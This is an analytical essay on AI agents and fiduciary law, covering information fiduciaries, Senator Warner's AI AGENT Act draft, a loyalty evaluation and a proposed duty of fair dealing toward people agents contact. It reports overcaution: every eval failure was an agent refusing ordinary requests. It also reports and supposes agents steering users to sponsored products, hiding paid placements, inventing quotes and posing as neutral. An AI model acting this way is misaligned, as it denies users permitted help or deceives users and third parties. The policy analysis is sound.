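In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, Solove credits the idea that online companies might be fiduciaries to the late Ian Kerr, who suggested it for internet services in 2001. Solove made a similar argument about personal data in a 2004 book.

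Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, popularized the idea in the mid-2010s as "information fiduciaries". He wanted, in part, to answer American companies' objection that a law restricting what they do with data restricts their speech. Hardly anyone thinks a doctor has a constitutional right to publish patients' records, and Balkin argued that companies that invite people's trust and collect their secrets are in a similar position to doctors. The duties he proposed were fairly light. A company could still make money from people's data, including through advertising, as long as it didn't betray the trust it had won.

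Richards and Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), arguing that a company should act in the best interests of the people who expose their data to it, and should not design its products to conflict with those interests. This duty covers more than betrayal, since an app that keeps people scrolling until 2 a.m. may break no promise, but it would be hard to argue that it serves their best interests.

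Solove's *Murky Consent* combines loyalty with consent. He argues that most consent to the use of data is a fiction, and that the law should treat it as something between a yes and a no. It should give the company only a weak licence, which a regulator could cancel, and the company would still owe four duties:

- to obtain consent appropriately
- not to thwart people's reasonable expectations
- to be loyal
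- not to create unreasonable risks

For example, if the woman accepted her assistant's terms in four seconds, the provider could use her calendar to arrange the plumber's visit, but it could not use her messages about the leak to sell her home insurance, even if the terms allowed it.

This approach requires someone other than the user to decide what users reasonably expect. That is easy for secret commissions, which practically nobody wants their assistant to take, but harder for personalised recommendations, which some people value and others find creepy. Solove's earlier worry about paternalism therefore applies to his own proposal, though less strongly than to a ban, because people can still say no.

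### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen published the best-known criticism of Balkin's idea, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, in 2019. They pointed out that the directors of a typical American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If Facebook earns more when users spend longer on the site and reveal more about themselves, its directors can't easily serve both shareholders and users.

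Khan and Pozen also feared that the duty would protect the companies. A court would be unlikely to hold that Facebook's whole advertising business was disloyal, so it would probably punish only the worst abuses. Facebook could then call itself a fiduciary and carry on, and lawmakers could lose interest in stronger measures such as breaking it up.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors have to pursue profit within the law. A company can't dump waste in a river just to please its shareholders, and if the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey that law too. He also saw the duty as adding to competition law, not replacing it.

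Balkin's reply largely answers the point about shareholders. Hospitals and investment firms also have owners, and *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that these institutions' duties to patients and clients sometimes override their duties to shareholders. The worry about business models is harder to dismiss, because a vague duty does little to restrain a company whose whole income depends on breaching it. This is less of a problem for an agent whose users pay $20 a month than for a free one funded by commissions, although a provider can collect both subscriptions and commissions.

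### The $450 purchase

Riedl and Desai describe an agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. It finds one seller asking $450 and another asking $425, and buys from the more expensive seller because the company behind the agent has a deal with them. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

An agent can be disloyal without anyone profiting. In another example from the paper, an agent picks a more expensive record player because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a value the agent acquired in training. Some users would gladly pay extra for that, but the agent should ask first.

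Companies that offer agents can cause the first kind of disloyalty quite easily, by adding instructions that the user never sees. Riedl and Desai point out that AI models generally give these instructions priority over the user's. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that no AI agent can give a user undivided loyalty, because the companies that train, host and adapt the model all shape what it does. This conclusion seems too strong. A lawyer who refuses to help a client commit fraud isn't disloyal, and neither is an agent whose safety rules stop it from helping with fraud. The rules that matter here are the ones that favour the company's income.

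*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains why the law can't simply treat the software as a human agent. Fines and bonuses work on people because people want money. An agent designed to seek money for itself would have a new conflict of interest with its user. Agents are also hard to monitor when they act faster than people can follow. The duty therefore has to fall on a company, and Kolt suggests presuming an action disloyal until someone explains how it served the user. That makes sense for the $450 purchase, because the provider can look up why the agent passed over the cheaper seller, and the user can't.

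#### Do courts need a new law?

Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can start imposing these duties now. He says Balkin's proposal failed because social media platforms had no defined purpose, and users didn't delegate much to them or depend on them as they would on an adviser. Companies now sell AI as an agent, adviser or therapist, which invites that kind of trust. Marks thinks courts should look at how a company markets and designs its system, what the system tells people about itself, and how they rely on it. The company that deploys the system would owe the duties and couldn't disclaim them in its standard terms.

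Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges would impose duties of loyalty on their own. An agency relationship normally requires the user to control the agent, and people have little control over the company behind their assistant. The two positions are partly compatible, because courts can recognise fiduciaries who aren't agents in the technical sense. But a court would have a much stronger reason to do so for a therapy chatbot that exploits a suicidal user than for an assistant that costs its user $25. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that such losses are usually small and invisible, so people have little reason to sue even if they could.

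They therefore want Congress to act, starting with fields such as health care and finance. Their statute would make developers and deployers disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent. It would also bar agents from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against users' interests. Companies could use the data only for the user's task unless the user gave informed consent to another use, and agents would have to ask before taking certain high-stakes actions. These last two obligations rely on consent, so they would have the same problems as consent if the requests became frequent. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, also wants designers of conversational agents to adopt fiduciary standards.

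### Have agents steered people for a provider's gain?

Booking software favored its owners over its users long before AI. In the early 1980s, airlines owned the computer systems that most American travel agents used, and displayed their own flights ahead of better ones from competitors. Federal regulators banned the biased displays in 1984.

AI models seem to do the same quite readily. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton of how models behave when a company's interests conflict with a user's. Most of the time, the models nudged people towards more expensive sponsored products, in some cases at twice the price of an identical alternative. They also recommended payday loans and failed to disclose paid placements. This fits the ebook experiment, in which a chatbot told to promote certain books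 got 61% of people to pick one. But both studies tested models in set-ups made by researchers, so neither shows a company actually doing this.

Owens and Law, who work for an advocacy group, also cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who used its AI assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that Sparky steers shoppers, because people with more to buy, such as those planning a large barbecue, have more use for an assistant.

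Providers' incentive to steer users against their interests is clearer than the evidence that they do it. If a provider with 10 million users steered each of them into overpaying by $25 once, the users would lose $250 million in total, but none would lose enough to hire a lawyer. Amazon has an agent that buys from other shops on a customer's behalf, and Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the company doesn't tell customers how its shopping assistant weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. Customers would therefore have trouble finding out if Amazon cheated them, though the lack of disclosure alone doesn't show that it does.

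### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would turn many of these ideas into federal law. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with an online platform that has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. According to a summary from Warner's office, agents with access to people's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

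The draft would require an agent to:

- avoid acting in ways that benefit the agent at the user's expense, foreseeably harm the user, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep the user's data secure and use it only for the task, never for advertising, profiling or sale
- keep records of what it does and show them to the user on request
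- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, in which case the other agent would owe the same duties

No contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" could waive these duties. The draft is stricter than the Stanford brief on this point, since users couldn't agree to let the agent use their data for advertising. The clause forbidding conduct that benefits the "agent" could be clearer, because the draft defines the agent as software, while a secret commission benefits the provider. The clause on reasonable expectations would probably cover the commission anyway.

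Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could revoke their registration. In return, large platforms would have to give registered agents access on the same terms as users. The law professor Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees promise in this access because independent agents could help people get past dark patterns and find better deals. People who run an agent for themselves would also have to register, which seems excessive for someone who only uses it for routine purchases.

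Each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated. The maximum penalty for breaking this kind of rule is a little over $50,000, so if each act of steering earned the provider $25, steering would lose money once more than 1 in 2,000 acts drew the maximum fine. Courts often set much lower fines, but even $500 per user would be twenty times the provider's gain.

Warner followed the draft with a bill in July, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the bill's number as 5051. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

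The duties in the June draft all protect the user. Platforms could shut out an agent that repeatedly helps with fraud, but the plumber isn't a platform, and a phone call to him would probably fall outside the draft.

### Testing an agent for loyalty

A law like this needs some way to tell whether an agent is loyal. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. He argues that companies building agents on these models could still promise specific duties in their own contracts, and that outsiders could test whether the agents kept those promises. Some companies that sell software to law firms already accept a limited role as the firm's agent, because this helps keep clients' communications privileged.

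Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. He gave an AI model a contract listing its duties and a file listing what the user allowed. Seven automatic checks tested for particular behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase or keeping a commission from influencing a recommendation. Another AI model judged whether each response was what a loyal agent would have done.

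| What the test scored | Consumer scenarios | Business scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement by an AI model | 33 of 40 passed | 7 of 7 passed |
| Gave a chance to confirm or correct | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Kept a commission from influencing the choice | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Put legal requirements before company policy | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

All seven failures came from too much caution. In one, a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, and the agent replied that its authorisation covered only purchases from certain shops. In another, it refused to recommend a restaurant. An agent that has just read a long list of duties may decide that doing nothing is safest.

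The test is weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three scenarios contained one. An agent that took the commission half the time would still have a one in eight chance of passing all three. Greenwood also tested only one model, GPT-4o mini, which was small and old by 2026. He acknowledges that he wrote or selected the scenarios himself, didn't measure how much the AI judge's scores vary, and didn't test long conversations or deliberate attempts to corrupt the agent. Putting a contract in the prompt also shows only that a model can follow loyal instructions, but the worry about the $450 purchase is that the provider will give the model disloyal ones.

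In one of the seven failures, the agent lost marks for loyalty by protecting someone other than the user. The user had asked for a credit report on a man called John Doe to give to a bank. Nothing in the request showed that John Doe had agreed, and the agent refused on privacy grounds. The test counted this as a failure because a loyal agent should have prepared the report with care.

### A more loyal agent may push harder

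That is the central problem with relying on loyalty to protect the plumber. Under these proposals, the woman's assistant doesn't owe him any duty, and he may end up worse off when it serves her well.

Collecting twenty quotes instead of three saves the user about $20 on average. A provider that stopped at three to save on phone bills would be putting its own costs ahead of its user's savings. A strict duty of loyalty would push it to call all twenty plumbers, which would leave the town's plumbers worse off, because they would get 2,000 calls a month instead of 300.

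Loyalty also affects what the assistant does with information. A human agent generally has to tell the principal anything useful about the deal, so an agent who learned that the plumber had missed his van payments would normally pass it on. The duty of confidentiality doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the woman's secrets.

Some of this is too pessimistic, because loyalty means serving what the user actually wants, and most people don't want their assistant to harass a plumber over $5. Agents also have no authority to break the law. But if a user does want every last dollar and says so, a loyal assistant would have to try to get it.

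Human agents also have a personal reason to refuse harmful instructions. In an example from *Agents Aren't Agents*, a seller tells an estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. The human agent refuses because she could lose her licence and the buyers could sue her. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and without safety training it might write the description. Fiduciary law treats the human agent's self-interest as the danger, but here it protects the buyers.

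Kolt accepts that loyalty to one person is too narrow and wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, but he leaves open how agents should weigh those interests. The woman would find it hard to trust an assistant that secretly decided the plumber deserved another $20, and the plumber couldn't rely on it either. It seems better to let the agent work for its user within firm limits that protect everyone else.

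A loyal assistant of his own would help the plumber by screening calls and negotiating for him. But Kolt notes that one company may run the agents on both sides. It would then know that she will pay up to $200 and that he would accept $110. Human agents normally need both clients' consent to represent both sides. A provider with millions of users would at least have to prove that it keeps the two sides' information separate.

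### The limits lawyers observe

Lawyers are a good model because they owe their clients strong loyalty and still have duties to other people. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, contain four that would matter to the plumber:

- A lawyer may not knowingly lie to anyone about a material fact. The assistant couldn't invent a competitor's quote.
- A lawyer may not pretend to be neutral with someone who has no lawyer, and must correct a misunderstanding about this. The assistant couldn't pose as a price-comparison service.
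- A lawyer may not go around another lawyer to speak to that lawyer's client about the case. If the plumber had his own assistant, hers would have to talk to it and not ring him at dinner.
- A lawyer may not use methods that serve no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone.

The first three would transfer to agents fairly well. The last would rarely help, because each of the twenty calls has a purpose. The rules also allow hard bargaining, and they would not stop a lawyer from mentioning the van payments if this served the client. Nobody needed a rule against collecting twenty quotes for a leaking pipe, because lawyers are too expensive to hire for that.

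Enforcement also differs, because a lawyer who lies can lose the right to practise. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be the registration in Warner's draft, if a provider could lose it for mistreating recipients as well as users.

### What existing law offers the plumber

Agency law does protect outsiders, mainly by ensuring that someone honours the deal. Riedl and Desai explain that if an agent hides that they are acting for someone else, the outsider can make the agent pay. AI agents have no money, but a similar rule could make the provider liable for the plumber's bill whenever its assistant concealed who it was acting for. Providers would then have a strong reason to disclose the woman's name, but the plumber would still have lost his evening.

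Negligence law wouldn't help the plumber either. He would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, breached it and caused him harm, and American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses between strangers, such as lost time and a slightly worse price. Fraud law is more promising for the invented quote, but it usually requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Marks mentions a proposal by Ian Ayres and Balkin to judge AI by objective standards instead, since software has no intentions that a court could examine. Even then, a plumber who lost $40 would be unlikely to sue.

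Consumer law could deal with small losses, but it mostly protects buyers, and the plumber is selling. The Federal Trade Commission is a partial exception because it also pursues companies that cheat small businesses. Under its policy on unfair practices, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so a provider whose agents cheated a million plumbers out of $40 each would be an obvious target. But the agency has to choose its cases, and private individuals can't sue under its main statute.

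### A duty of fair dealing towards recipients

The remaining option is a new duty that providers would owe directly to the people their agents contact. American contract law imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing, but it generally begins only once there is a contract, so it doesn't cover the negotiation. German law can hold people liable for careless or dishonest conduct during negotiations. English courts have refused to recognise a general duty to negotiate in good faith, reasoning that each side is entitled to pursue its own interests.

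The English objection is a good one against a duty to serve the plumber's best interests, because the assistant can't do that while trying to lower his price. But a duty of fair dealing need not require it. American estate agents work for their clients and still have to treat the other side honestly, and in many states a seller's agent must disclose known serious defects. Solove's duties are similar. He wrote about companies that collect data, but a plumber's "sure" to a machine is as murky as a click on a banner, and an agent that relies on it could owe the plumber a duty not to thwart his reasonable expectations.

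The table compares how the different rules would treat what the assistant might do to the plumber. The last column is a proposal.

| What the assistant does | Loyalty to the user | Lawyers' limits | Fair dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggles hard but honestly | Encourages it | Allow it | Allows it |
| Invents a competitor's quote | Little protection beyond the general law | Forbid it | Forbids it |
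| Poses as a neutral service | Little protection beyond the general law | Forbid it | Forbids it |
| Uses his missed van payments against him | May encourage it | Mostly allow it | Forbids it |
| Calls all twenty plumbers about one leak | Encourages it | Allow it | Limits it |
| Rings again after he has told it to stop | May encourage it | Allow it unless it is harassment | Forbids it |

The limit on calls would be the hardest to write because the right number depends on the job. Five plumbers may be plenty for a dripping tap but too few for a flood on Christmas Eve. A regulator could set a low default and let the provider exceed it in emergencies if it records the reason. The ban on further calls would have to cover all of a provider's agents. Otherwise, the plumber would have to refuse each household's agent separately.

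The duty would make each household pay about $12 more, because the expected best price is about $117 with five quotes and $105 with twenty. Much of that $12 would go to the plumbers, who would also get 500 calls a month between them instead of 2,000. Users shouldn't be able to waive the duty, since it isn't owed to them.

To make the duty worth enforcing, the law could set a fixed sum for each breach, as it does for unlawful robocalls. If the sum were $500, a plumber who lost $40 to an invented quote would have a reason to complain. The provider would have a much stronger reason to prevent the lie, because it would owe $500 even though most of the $40 went to its user. The plumber would still have to discover that the quote was false, so the provider would need to keep a record of where its agent got the figure.
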